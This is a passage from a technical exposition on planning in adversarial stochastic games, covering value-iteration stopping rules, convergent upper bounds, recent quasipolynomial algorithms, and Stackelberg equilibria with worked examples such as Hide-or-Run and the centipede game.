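Hansen and colleagues describe a version of strategy iteration (also called policy iteration) that avoids this by changing the mixture in a state only when the change raises the estimate there. The same rule works for value iteration. If the planner keeps, for each state, the mixture from the last update that raised its estimate, the resulting policy guarantees at least the current estimate in every state. This guarantee could fail only if the adversary could keep play going forever among states with equal, positive estimates. Each state's mixture would then rely on estimates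 that the next states had reached in an earlier round, so following the play would lead to ever earlier rounds, which is impossible because there are only finitely many.

A planner can also check any finished policy by fixing it and solving the adversary's MDP as a linear program. This gives the policy's exact worst-case probability of success, which would be 0 for the robot that always hides.

### When the estimates stop changing

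Niu and Clark stop when no estimate changes by more than a threshold $\delta$. They prove that a small enough $\delta$ makes the final error as small as the user wants, but the right $\delta$ depends on the game, and they give no way to find it.

In Hide-or-Run, the $k$th update raises the estimate by

$$\frac{k}{k+1}-\frac{k-1}{k}=\frac{1}{k(k+1)},$$

while the remaining error is $1/(k+1)$. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, the planner stops after 1,000 updates. The estimate is then 0.9990, so the error is about $10^{-3}$, a thousand times the last change. To bring the error down to $10^{-6}$, the planner would need about a million updates and a threshold near $10^{-12}$.

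In other games, the computed policy falls much further short of the optimal value. Suppose a robot faces a jammed door, and each attempt to open it succeeds with probability 0.001. If the robot keeps trying, it eventually gets through with probability 1. The planner's first update raises its estimate of this probability from 0 to 0.001. If the planner is set to stop when an update changes the estimate by 0.001 or less, it stops there and reports 0.001. If the robot could instead cross a bridge that holds with probability 0.5, the planner would send it over the bridge, halving its chance of success.

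Niu and Clark's faster variant, which ignores any increase by a factor of $1+\epsilon$ or less, also stops too early. In Hide-or-Run, the ratio between one estimate and the next is

$$\frac{(k+1)/(k+2)}{k/(k+1)}=1+\frac{1}{k(k+2)}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, the planner accepts the step from 9/10 to 10/11 because the ratio is $1+1/99$, but stops there because the next ratio is only $1+1/120$. The estimate is 0.09 too low, nine times $\epsilon$. For the jammed door, the same rule stops at 0.092 when the true probability is 1. Niu and Clark prove that the last change under this rule is below $\epsilon$, but this doesn't limit the estimate's distance from the true value.

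These errors can only make the estimate too low, because an estimate that starts from zero never exceeds the true value. The controller can count on at least the reported probability if it uses the mixtures that produced it. It may still miss a better policy that the planner would have found if it had run longer.

Stopping when two successive value estimates are close is unsafe but common in practice. Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues (2022), in *Value iteration for simple stochastic games*, report that PRISM-games, a widely used program for checking stochastic games, used this test and could therefore return arbitrarily imprecise results.

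Adding a discount close to 1 doesn't solve the problem cheaply. In Hide-or-Run with a reward of 1 on arriving home, discounting multiplies the value of the table by $\gamma$, so $v=\gamma/(2-v)$ and

$$v=1-\sqrt{1-\gamma}.$$

Discounting with $\gamma=0.99$ lowers the computed value by 10%, from 1 to 0.9. Getting within 0.001 of the true value requires $\gamma=0.999999$. Eisentraut and colleagues discuss an equivalent approach, in which every action has a tiny chance of ending the game in failure. Even for a turn-based game with 27 states, that chance must be smaller than standard machine precision to recover the exact values.

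### Games that need astronomically many rounds

How long a planner has to wait depends on how cautious a good policy must be. Hansen and colleagues measure this by a policy's patience, $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest positive probability that it assigns to any action. They consider games in which each pair of actions leads to one definite next state. Suppose such a game has $N$ states in which play is still going on, and the controller has an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy of patience $\ell$. Then after

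$$T=c\,N\,\ell^{N}$$

updates, the estimates are within $\varepsilon+e^{-c}$ of the true values.

The proof considers play in which the controller follows its policy and the adversary gives its best reply. From any state where the adversary can't rule out success, the controller reaches the target within $N$ steps with probability at least $\ell^{-N}$. The chance that play is still undecided after $T$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\ell^{-N})^{c\,\ell^N}\le e^{-c}$, so a time limit of $T$ steps lowers the controller's chance of reaching the target by at most this amount. In Hide-or-Run, $N=1$, and a policy that runs with probability 0.01 has patience 100. With $c=5$, the bound on the error after 500 updates is 0.017, and the actual error is 0.002.

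However, $\ell$ can be enormous. Hansen and colleagues study a game in which the adversary repeatedly picks a number from 1 to $m$ and the controller tries to guess it. The controller loses if a guess is too high, goes back to zero correct guesses if it is too low, and wins after $N$ correct guesses in a row. With $N=1$ and $m=2$ this is Hide-or-Run, where the controller runs by guessing 2 and the adversary throws by picking 1. The value is 1 for every $N$ and $m$, since a patient enough controller can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

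Hansen and colleagues ran their version of strategy iteration on the case with seven correct guesses in a row and $m=2$. The table gives the algorithm's estimate for the start of the game.

| Rounds | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

Each hundredfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 0.06 to the estimate. After $10^8$ rounds the estimate was only a quarter of the true value, and the run had to end because the computer's arithmetic could no longer represent the policy. A policy that guarantees more than 0.9 needs probabilities written to about 64 decimal digits. The estimate rises so slowly that a planner set to stop when the starting state's value changed by less than $10^{-6}$ would probably have stopped between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, with an estimate of about 0.15.

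In general, with $m$ actions for each player, both value iteration and strategy iteration can need

$$2^{m^{\Theta(N)}}$$

rounds before the estimate is of any use, where $\Theta(N)$ stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to $N$. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of states. Strategy iteration is never behind value iteration after the same number of rounds, but on these games that hardly helps. Even with a single undecided state, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

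These are worst cases for two particular algorithms. A planner can also express the condition that the value is at least $p$ as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities and decide whether it has a solution, which takes only polynomial memory. Hansen and colleagues call this method astronomically more practical than strategy iteration on their guessing games, though still not practical. Grobelna and colleagues mention a newer algorithm whose running time is only singly exponential in the number of states, and leave a practical comparison with value iteration for future work.

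### Why upper bounds get stuck

A planner doesn't need a worst-case formula if it can bound its error as it runs. One way to do this is to run a second value iteration from above. This upper estimate starts at 1 everywhere except in states where success is known to be impossible. Updates preserve order, so the upper estimate never falls below the true value. If it converged to the true value, the planner could stop as soon as the two estimates were close enough.

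On the icy yard, the robot's upper estimate stays at 1. It starts there, and hiding appears to be worth 1 only because the current estimate is 1, so the next estimate is also 1.

End components cause the problem. An end component is a set of states in which play can stay forever if both players cooperate, and in which every state can be reached from every other. On the icy yard, the position behind the wall is an end component, because play stays there if the robot hides and the adversary waits. Grobelna and colleagues prove that the upper estimates converge to the true values in any game where all end components lie inside the target or the hopeless states.

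Some end components do not stop the upper estimate from converging to the true value. Suppose a snowball now knocks out a robot that hides, while a robot that runs past the thrower gets home. The robot's best mixture always includes some running, because hiding alone would lose to a throw. Play therefore eventually leaves the end component whatever the adversary does, and the upper estimate falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.64 and continues towards the true value of 1/2.

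An end component causes trouble if two conditions hold in each of its states under the current estimates. First, the controller has a best mixture against which the adversary can keep play inside the component. Second, that mixture looks better than every mixture that has some chance of leaving whatever the adversary does. Grobelna and colleagues call such a component bloated, and prove that the game contains one whenever the upper estimates converge to something above the true values.

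### Earlier stopping rules that failed

In an MDP, a planner can merge each end component into a single state, because the controller can move freely between the component's states and they all have the same value. This no longer works with an adversary, who may be able to keep the controller from reaching the best exit. Researchers therefore keep the states separate and lower the upper estimates of their values to what the controller could get by leaving the component.

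In a concurrent game, the value of leaving is hard to determine. In Hide-or-Run, the robot can leave against a waiting adversary only by running, but running guarantees nothing because the adversary can throw. A planner that lowered the upper estimate to 0 would make the largest possible error, since the true value is 1. The robot gets close to 1 by running with a very small probability and otherwise hiding. As that probability goes to 0, the strategy approaches always hiding, which never gets the robot out if the adversary keeps waiting.

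The first published stopping rule for concurrent games sometimes gave upper bounds below the true values, a mistake that Grobelna and colleagues describe as irreparable. Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar then proposed a rule that lowers the estimates inside end components in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019). Křetínský and two other colleagues showed in the 2025 paper that this rule can fail to converge. The rule checks individual actions to judge whether play leaves a component, but in a concurrent game this depends on how the players randomize over their actions.

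### Upper bounds that converge

The 2025 method, called bounded value iteration, repeats four steps:

1. Update the lower and upper estimates in every state.
2. Find the bloated end components for the current upper estimates.
3. In each one, compute the most that the controller could get by leaving from any of its states, and lower every higher upper estimate to that figure. Then set aside the states with the best exit and treat any end components among the rest in the same way.
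4. Stop if the two estimates differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every state.

To compute the value of leaving from one state, the planner shrinks that state's table. It keeps only the adversary's actions that trap a controller using its favoured mixtures. Of the controller's actions, it keeps only those that can escape the trap and that the favoured mixtures never use. The value of this smaller table is the exit value. This reflects how the controller would play, using the favoured mixture nearly all the time and an escaping action with a tiny probability.

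On the icy yard, the robot's favoured action is to hide, the adversary's trap is to wait, and the robot's escape is to run. The smaller table has one entry, $(1+U)/3$, where $U$ is the current upper estimate. Lowering $U$ to this entry is safe because a robot facing an adversary who always waits has to run at some point, and running is worth at most $(1+U)/3$.

| Rounds | Lower estimate | Upper estimate, plain updates | Upper estimate, lowered |
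|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.519 |
| 6 | 0.477 | 1 | 0.501 |
| 9 | 0.493 | 1 | 0.500 |

After nine rounds, the planner has computed the value to within 0.01. If it has kept the mixtures that last raised the lower estimates, its policy's guarantee is also within 0.01 of the best possible.

In Hide-or-Run the smaller table contains the entry 1, so the upper estimate correctly stays at 1. The gap after $k$ rounds is $1/(k+1)$, so the planner needs 1,000 rounds to bring it below 0.001. The simple test with $\delta=10^{-6}$ also takes 1,000 rounds, but the gap shows that the remaining error is 0.001, not 0.000001.

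The method still takes a doubly exponential number of rounds in the worst case, because in the guessing games an upper estimate of 1 is correct from the start and all the delay comes from the lower estimate. A planner that stops early can still report that the value lies between, say, 0.2 and 1, and the wide gap shows that the computation is unfinished.

A simpler upper bound is sometimes enough. If the planner fixes any adversary policy and solves the controller's MDP against it, the result is at least the value of the game. On the icy yard, fixing "always wait" gives exactly 1/2 in one computation. A weak adversary policy gives a loose bound, though, and value iteration isn't guaranteed to produce a good one.

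### When the adversary sees each command

In turn-based games, pure stationary policies are optimal, so the controller can attain the value, not just approach it. But the value may be lower than when both players choose simultaneously. In Hide-or-Run, it drops from 1 to 0 if the adversary sees the robot's choice first, because the adversary can throw when the robot runs and wait when the robot hides.

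False solutions and stuck upper bounds also occur in turn-based games. Eisentraut and colleagues (2022) give an example in which play can pass back and forth between two states forever. The controller's only alternative is a gamble that succeeds, fails or leaves the state unchanged, each with probability 1/3. The value is 1/2, but the upper estimate stays at 1. Their method lowers the estimates using single actions, which is sufficient in turn-based games because neither player needs to randomise. In their experiments, computing the upper bounds often added negligible work.

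Value iteration also needs far fewer rounds in the worst case. An exponential number of rounds is enough to find the exact values of a turn-based game, because the planner can then round its estimates to the right fractions. As of 2022, the known upper bounds on the running time of value iteration, strategy iteration and quadratic programming were all exponential, and nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm.

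In October 2026, two groups lowered the limit to quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. OpenAI's algorithm decides which states of a turn-based game have a non-negative long-run average reward, a problem that includes reachability. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives its running time as $2^{O((\log L)^2)}$ for a game whose description has $L$ bits. The algorithm is in one of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6 (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). An unreleased internal AI model produced the manuscripts, according to the online guide *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

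Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a similar result by a different route. Their algorithm works for any contraction, whether or not it comes from a game. It keeps a box that is certain to contain the solution, works out for each coordinate which of two opposite faces it can safely move inwards, and so shrinks every side by an eighth per round. For a game with $n$ states, the running time is at most

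$$\left(\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 n}$$

for some constant $C$, whereas the number of rounds of value iteration grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The algorithm solves turn-based reachability games exactly, through discounted games with $\gamma$ extremely close to 1. It also approximates the values of Shapley's discounted concurrent games.

In November, Lu and colleagues added a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games with a fixed number $k$ of random positions. For a game of size $N$ it takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, regardless of how large the rewards are or how small the probabilities. This helps little with a drone in gusty wind, where almost every move is random and $k$ is nearly as large as the game. No one has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for all turn-based games. The quasipolynomial limits are also too high to use as estimates of running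 time. If the hidden constant were 1, OpenAI's limit for a description of 1,000 bits would be about $2^{99}$ operations.

Concurrent reachability remains hard. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm can handle updates without a discount, but it then finds only an estimate that one more update would barely change. In Hide-or-Run, an estimate of 0.999 would barely change, although the true value is 1. On the icy yard, an estimate of 1 does not change at all, although the true value is 1/2. Adding a discount would make the solution unique, but for the guessing games $\gamma$ would have to be so close to 1 that the number of digits needed to write it grows exponentially with the number of states.

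## An adversary with its own aims or a mistaken view of the policy

So far, the adversary has wanted only to harm the controller. But a thief who tampers with a delivery drone wants the parcel, which a crash would destroy. A planner can still treat the thief as a pure enemy, because the max-min guarantee covers every adversary policy, but the resulting policy may give up reward to guard against attacks that no thief would make. A planner who knows the adversary's aims can instead use a general-sum game, in which the controller and the adversary have separate reward functions, $r_C$ and $r_A$.

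Planning is harder when the adversary has its own aims. In a zero-sum game, value iteration needs only one number per state, because the adversary's expected future reward is the negative of the controller's. In a general-sum game, the adversary's response depends on its own future rewards, which depend on what the controller will do in later states. Changing the controller's policy in one state can therefore change the adversary's behavior in another, and value iteration doesn't account for this because it solves each state separately.

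### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Suppose the controller commits to a policy $\mu$ and the adversary knows it. Let $J_C$ and $J_A$ be the two players' expected rewards. The adversary's best responses now maximise its own reward:

$$BR(\mu)=\arg\max_{\tau} J_A(s_0;\mu,\tau).$$

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the controller's policy attains

$$\max_{\mu}\;\max_{\tau\in BR(\mu)} J_C(s_0;\mu,\tau).$$

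The second maximum is a tie-breaking rule. If several responses are equally good for the adversary, the adversary picks the one that is best for the controller. In a zero-sum game the rule has no effect, since all best responses leave the controller with the same reward.

Even if the adversary won't break ties in the controller's favor, the controller can often get the same result, or very nearly, by changing its policy slightly so that the adversary strictly prefers the reply the controller wants. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) also mentions a more conservative "weak" version of the equilibrium.

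### The centipede game

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) uses the centipede game to show how local improvement fails. Players alternate turns, either taking, which ends the game, or continuing to the next state.

| State | Player to move | Controller's payoff if that player takes | Adversary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
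| 1 | Controller | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Adversary | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Controller | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Adversary | 2 | 4 |

The adversary's best move in state 4 is to take. A planner that works backwards from there has the controller take in state 3, because a payoff of 3 is better than 2. The adversary then takes in state 2, because 2 is better than 1, and the controller takes in state 1, because 1 is better than 0. The game therefore ends at once with payoffs (1, 0).

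If the controller commits to continuing in both of its states, the adversary continues in state 2 and takes in state 4, and the payoffs are (2, 4). Local improvement never finds this policy, because changing the action in only state 1 or only state 3 appears to lower the controller's payoff by 1. The gain appears only if the planner changes both actions and accounts for the adversary's new reply.

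The controller can do even better by randomising. If it takes in state 3 with probability $q$, the adversary expects $q+4(1-q)=4-3q$ from continuing in state 2 and 2 from taking, so the adversary is willing to continue as long as $q\le 2/3$. The controller's reward is then $3q+2(1-q)=2+q$, so its best choice is $q=2/3$, which gives it 8/3.

At exactly $q=2/3$ the adversary is indifferent between taking and continuing, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the adversary takes, the controller gets nothing. With $q=0.66$ the adversary strictly prefers to continue, and the controller still gets 2.66.

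The 8/3 figure depends on knowing what the adversary wants. An adversary who only wanted to hurt the controller would take in state 2, so the most the controller can guarantee is 1. Working backwards gives the max-min reward in this game, but not the best reward against this particular adversary.

### Threats that need memory

Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) originally stated in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* that stationary policies are enough in general-sum games. They withdrew the theorem in a corrected version and gave a counterexample suggested by Vincent Conitzer.

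Play passes through two states in a fixed order and then effectively ends. In the first, the adversary can either do nothing or take a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, which makes the controller lose a large amount $M$. In the second, the controller can penalize the adversary by $M$ without losing anything itself. A stationary policy cannot depend on what the adversary did earlier, so the adversary always takes the reward and the controller loses $M$. A controller with memory can announce that it will penalize the adversary only for taking the reward. The adversary then does nothing, and the controller loses nothing. Since $M$ can be any size, the best stationary policy can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory.

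If the state recorded the adversary's last action, the controller could make the same threat with a stationary policy. Value iteration still might not find that policy, because the controller gains nothing by imposing the fine once play reaches the second state. If imposing the fine cost the controller even a cent, no update would select it.

Vorobeychik and Singh note two exceptions: stationary policies do suffice in zero-sum games and in team games, where both players have the same rewards.

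### When value iteration converges

Bucarey and colleagues study a version of value iteration that keeps two estimates per state, one for each player's future reward. Each update solves a one-shot strong Stackelberg game in every state. They prove that the iteration converges if the adversary cares only about its immediate reward or if its actions do not affect the next state.

In both cases the adversary's preferences depend only on current rewards, so the update is a contraction for the controller's values, as in the zero-sum Stackelberg games of Goktas and colleagues. Repeating the update finds the stationary policy that is best from every starting state. With discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the error after $n$ updates is at most $2\gamma^n r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

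An input override normally affects the next state, so only the result for short-sighted adversaries is much use here. Value iteration can also converge to a bad policy. In Conitzer's game, neither player affects the order of the states, so the other condition holds and value iteration converges, but the resulting policy loses $M$.

Without these conditions, a stationary policy that is best from every starting state may not exist. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) gives an example with two states. The controller earns 1 at each step that the adversary stays in its current state, but the adversary earns a reward for moving to the other state. The controller can keep the adversary in one state only by threatening a large enough penalty in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that keeps the adversary in state 1 gives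 the controller a value of 10 from state 1 and 9 from state 2. A policy that keeps it in state 2 gives 9 from state 1 and 10 from state 2, and no stationary policy gives 10 from both.

### A cycle in value iteration

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study a version in which the adversary sees the controller's action at each step. They note that the updates may enter a limit cycle instead of converging, with the resulting policies forming a periodic orbit. They don't give an example, but a small one is easy to build.

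Suppose an intruder can either break into a drone's radio link or leave. If it leaves, the game ends with a reward of 12 for the controller and 0 for the intruder. If it breaks in, the controller can shut the link down or wait. Shutting it down ends the game with 10 for the controller and −1 for the intruder. Waiting gives the controller 0 and the intruder 1, and the intruder then chooses again. The discount factor is 0.9 for both players.

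The table shows value iteration from estimates of zero, with the estimated rewards of the controller and the intruder in brackets.

| Update | Intruder's choice | Controller's choice after a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leave (12, 0) | shut down (10, −1) |
| 2 | leave (12, 0) | wait (10.8, 1) |
| 3 | break in (9.72, 0.9) | wait (10.8, 1) |
| 4 | break in (9.72, 0.9) | shut down (10, −1) |
| 5 | leave (12, 0) | shut down (10, −1) |

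The fifth update gives the same result as the first, so the updates cycle forever. When the planner expects the intruder to leave next time, waiting looks better than shutting down. But waiting makes breaking in profitable, and once the planner expects break-ins, shutting down looks better again.

This process always misses a good stationary policy, in which the controller commits to waiting half the time. A break-in then gains the intruder nothing on average, so the tie-breaking rule makes it leave. The controller gets 12 if the intruder has not yet broken in and 10.4 if it has, and no stationary policy does better from either state.

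Jeong and Lee prove an error bound for estimates $Q_k$ after $k$ updates, compared with a fixed point $Q_*$, for rewards of at most 1 in size:

$$\lVert Q_k-Q_*\rVert\le\frac{6\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}+\frac{3\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far one player's estimate can drop if only the other player changes its action. The first term vanishes as $k$ grows, but the second doesn't. The bound also requires a fixed point, which the game with the intruder doesn't have.

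The only $\epsilon$ that Jeong and Lee prove to be large enough in every game is $2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.8$ this makes the bound's second term 150, although no estimate can be wrong by more than 10. In their experiment, $\epsilon$ has to be at least 0.5, so the bound never falls below 7.5, while the controller's true values are all below 3. The experiment couldn't have cycled because it has only one state. After the first update, each player's estimates equal its immediate rewards plus a constant, and the players' choices never change.

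### Policy iteration that never gets worse

Kudo and Akimoto also explain that when value iteration does reach a fixed point, the controller's policy is optimal against an adversary whose expectations about later states stay the same whatever the controller does. In the centipede game, this adversary would still take in state 2 if the controller switched to continuing in state 3. An adversary playing a real best response would account for the switch.

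Kudo and Akimoto's policy iteration uses the adversary's full best response instead. Given the current policy $f$, it computes the controller's true reward $V^f(s)$ from every state $s$. For a candidate $f'$, it computes the adversary's best response to the whole of $f'$, then the controller's reward for one step of $f'$ followed by $V^f$. It accepts $f'$ only if this reward is at least $V^f(s)$ in every state. They prove that the controller's true reward then never falls in any state, and that the rewards converge.

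But the limit is not guaranteed to be a good policy. Kudo and Akimoto aim for Pareto-optimality, meaning that no other stationary policy does at least as well from every state and better from some state. They guarantee this only when the controller's objective counts only its immediate reward, so the guarantee does not cover most missions.

Even a Pareto-optimal policy can be a poor choice for a controller that knows where it starts. In the centipede game with negligible discounting, if the initial policy takes in state 3 with probability above 2/3, the method cannot lower this probability, because that would reduce the reward from state 3. The adversary therefore keeps taking in state 2, and the final policy takes immediately in state 1 for a reward of 1. This policy is Pareto-optimal because no policy earns more than 3 from state 3, but play starts in state 1 and never reaches state 3.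 If the initial probability is below 2/3, the method can reach a reward of 8/3.

### Restoring the recursion

A planner can restore the recursion by adding the missing information to the state. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) does this for games where the players decide when to stop. It defines $v(x,w)$ as the most the controller can get from state $x$ while leaving the adversary with an expected reward of exactly $w$.

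In the centipede game, the controller can leave the adversary with any $w$ from 1 to 4 in state 3, by choosing how often to take. Its own reward is then

$$v(3,w)=3-\frac{w-1}{3}.$$

The adversary continues in state 2 only if $w$ is at least 2. The best such choice is $w=2$, which again gives the controller 8/3. The planner still works backwards, but it keeps a curve of possible rewards for each state instead of a single pair.

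Dibangoye and colleagues have a more general method for games with a fixed number of steps. The planner chooses the controller's rules one step at a time. For every way the adversary might have replied so far, it stores the probabilities of the possible histories, which also determine both players' expected rewards up to that point. Dibangoye and colleagues call this collection a credible set. After the last step, the planner finds the reply that gives the adversary the most reward and evaluates the controller's rules by the controller's reward under that reply.

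If $c$ is a credible set and $T(c,\delta)$ is the set that follows when the controller adopts rule $\delta$, the values satisfy

$$v_t(c)=\max_{\delta}\, v_{t+1}\big(T(c,\delta)\big).$$

This is an ordinary one-player planning problem without chance moves, and Dibangoye and colleagues prove that it preserves the controller's optimal reward. However, it has infinitely many states, and each is a much larger object than a state of the original game.

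They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a pure stationary policy can earn the controller a given reward. In their construction, the adversary first decides whether to take part. If it does, the controller moves alone, and its route determines both players' rewards. The controller needs a route that earns it the required reward and leaves the adversary no worse off than if it had refused. Finding such a route can be as hard as finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, 2012) gave earlier complexity results, which Bucarey and colleagues describe as showing that the problem is NP-hard for any positive discount factor shared by both players.

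In practice, Dibangoye and colleagues' algorithm samples some of the credible sets and solves a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) at each update. Its error bound depends on $\sigma$, the largest distance from any credible set to the nearest sampled one. For six steps with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most $m$, the bound is about $30m\sigma$. Guaranteeing an error below 1% of $m$ would require $\sigma$ below about 1/3000, and so a very dense sample of an enormous space.

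The table gives the controller's reward and the running time in seconds for their six-step games. Backward induction here uses the adversary's full future reward, as in the centipede calculation above.

| Game | Credible sets, policy with memory | Credible sets, policy without memory | Backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 (3.68) | 4.67 (0.11) | 1 (0.17) |
| Match | 0 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) | −2000 (0.03) |
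| Dec-Tiger | 120 (0.45) | 120 (0.30) | 120 (0.20) |
| MABC | 5.93 (208.6) | 5.93 (0.59) | 5.93 (0.09) |
| Patrolling | 0 (66.23) | 0 (4.0) | 0 (0.14) |

The new method does better than backward induction in Centipede and Match. In the other three games, the players' interests are either the same or directly opposed, so backward induction is already correct, and on MABC it was over 2,000 times as fast as the new method. Dibangoye and colleagues describe Centipede as a game that depends on history, but the policy without memory did just as well there. Memory helped only in Match. Two older methods, which search the adversary's policies or encode the whole game in one program, failed to finish any three-step game within ten minutes.

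### Several tasks and a biased adversary

An adversary may also behave unexpectedly because it is wrong about the controller's policy. Niu and colleagues study such an adversary against a controller that has several tasks and may not be able to finish them all under attack. Each task $\varphi_i$ is a temporal-logic formula with a reward $r(\varphi_i)$, which the controller receives when it first completes the task. The controller maximises the expected total reward, so it gives up the less valuable tasks first, an approach called minimum-violation synthesis. The planner combines the game with one automaton per task, as it does for a single task.

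The adversary watches the controller to learn its policy $\mu$, but its estimate stays too close to its starting assumption that every action is equally likely. Niu and colleagues call this anchoring bias. If the controller has $|U_C(s)|$ actions in state $s$, the adversary believes that its policy is

$$\tilde\mu(s,u)=\frac{\alpha}{|U_C(s)|}+(1-\alpha)\,\mu(s,u).$$

The adversary plays a best response to its estimate $\tilde\mu$ instead of the controller's actual policy $\mu$. At $\alpha=0$ it knows the policy exactly, and at $\alpha=1$ it has learned nothing. If the controller goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, an adversary with $\alpha=0.5$ believes the split is 70% to 30%.

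Niu and colleagues describe the game as general-sum, but at $\alpha=0$ it is zero-sum. Let $V_C$ and $V_A$ be the two players' expected rewards for a given pair of policies. The adversary loses whatever the controller gains, so when $\tilde\mu=\mu$, the rewards cancel if the equations for $V_C$ and $V_A$ are added. Their sum $D=V_C+V_A$ satisfies

$$D(s)=\sum_{s'}P^{\mu\tau}(s,s')\,D(s').$$

Both players' future rewards are zero once every task is settled. If play is certain to reach that point, $D$ is zero everywhere and $V_A=-V_C$, so an ordinary linear program in each state is enough. For $\alpha>0$, the adversary still wants to minimise the controller's reward, but the reward it expects and the reward the controller actually gets no longer add up to zero.

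### The program solved at each round

With a biased adversary, the planner must choose a policy $\mu$ and ensure that the reply it assumes from the adversary is a best response to $\tilde\mu$. Niu and colleagues build on a mathematical program by Vorobeychik and Singh that does both at once for stationary policies. This program multiplies the controller's probabilities by unknown future rewards, which makes it nonlinear and very hard to solve.

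Vorobeychik and Singh avoid the products by restricting each probability to a short list of values. In their tests on random games with six states and five allowed values, the restricted program took 25 seconds on average, compared with 1,964 seconds for the nonlinear one. It also found better policies, because the nonlinear solver often stopped at poor ones.

Niu and colleagues instead fix the future rewards at the previous round's estimates $V_C^k$ and $V_A^k$. Let $B_C(s,\mu,a)$ be the controller's expected reward if the adversary plays $a$ now and the estimates are right afterwards. Let $B_A(s,\tilde\mu,a)$ be what the adversary expects. Each round solves

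$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_s w(s)\,V_C(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & V_C(s)\le B_C(s,\mu,a)+\big(1-\tau(s,a)\big)Z,\\ & B_A(s,\tilde\mu,a)\le V_A(s)\le B_A(s,\tilde\mu,a)+\big(1-\tau(s,a)\big)Z\end{aligned}$$

for every state $s$ and adversary action $a$. The variable $\tau(s,a)$ is 1 for the adversary's chosen action and 0 for the others, and $Z$ is a very large number. For the chosen action, the last line makes $V_A(s)$ equal to the adversary's expected reward, which must be at least as high as for any other action. For the other actions, $Z$ switches off the upper limits.

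The weights $w(s)$ are the probabilities of starting in each state. If the robot always starts in the same state, all the other weights are zero, and poor actions in those other states don't worsen the program's objective. The proof that each round gives the best one-step update therefore holds only if every state has a positive weight.

The algorithm starts from several randomly chosen policies. For each one, it computes the adversary's best response and uses the resulting rewards as the first estimates. It then repeats the program until the weighted reward rises by no more than a small threshold, and keeps the best result from all the starts. Niu and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee a global optimum, but that more starting points can improve the result.

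### Testing the convergence proof

Niu and colleagues state in a theorem that their algorithm converges in finite time. In the proof, they treat $V_C^k$ as the exact long-run reward of the policy from round $k$ and conclude that this reward never falls from one round to the next. But according to another result in the paper, $V_C^k$ is only a one-step update of $V_C^{k-1}$. This update generally equals the exact long-run reward only once the estimates have stopped changing.

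At $\alpha=0$ the argument is easy to repair. The first estimates are the true worst-case rewards of some policy, so the first update can't lower them. Updates preserve order, so no later update lowers them either. The estimates also can't exceed the total reward for all tasks, so they converge.

When $\alpha>0$, the reward can fall. Suppose an adversary with $\alpha=0.5$ can push a robot into one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, the robot always completes a task with a reward of 5. The left-hand room has three doors. One leads to a task with a reward of 10, and the other two lead to nothing. The initial policy picks the door to the task with probability 0.6, so the expected reward in the left-hand room is 6.

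The adversary values the left-hand room at $0.5\times\tfrac{10}{3}+0.5\times6=4.67$. This is less than 5, so the adversary pushes the robot left, and the robot earns 6. In the first round, the planner improves the policy so that it always picks the good door in the left-hand room. The adversary now values that room at 6.67, so in the next round it pushes the robot right, and the robot's reward falls to 5.

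The algorithm stops at this point because the weighted reward fell, and it continues only when the reward rises by more than the threshold. Since the weighted reward is bounded, it can rise by that much only a finite number of times, so the algorithm always stops. The theorem is therefore right that the algorithm finishes, but we can infer little from this about the policy it returns.

The best policy here picks the good door with probability 2/3. The adversary then values both rooms at 5, breaks the tie in the controller's favor, and pushes the robot left, where it earns 6.67. As in the centipede game, the controller gains by committing to something that looks like a mistake in that room alone. If every state has a positive weight, restarts don't help in this game, because from any start the planner first optimizes the policy in the left-hand room and ends with 5.

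### The robot study

The published version by Niu and colleagues tests the method on a robot in a building with nine square regions, each one metre wide. Both players choose among north, south, east and west. When the adversary tampers with an input, the robot makes its intended move with probability 0.6. In one region, the ECE lab, the adversary can block every move, for example by closing the door.

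| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Visit the CPS lab, then the ECE lab, then the classroom, avoiding the obstacle | 50 |
| Visit the CPS lab, then the classroom, avoiding the obstacle | 20 |
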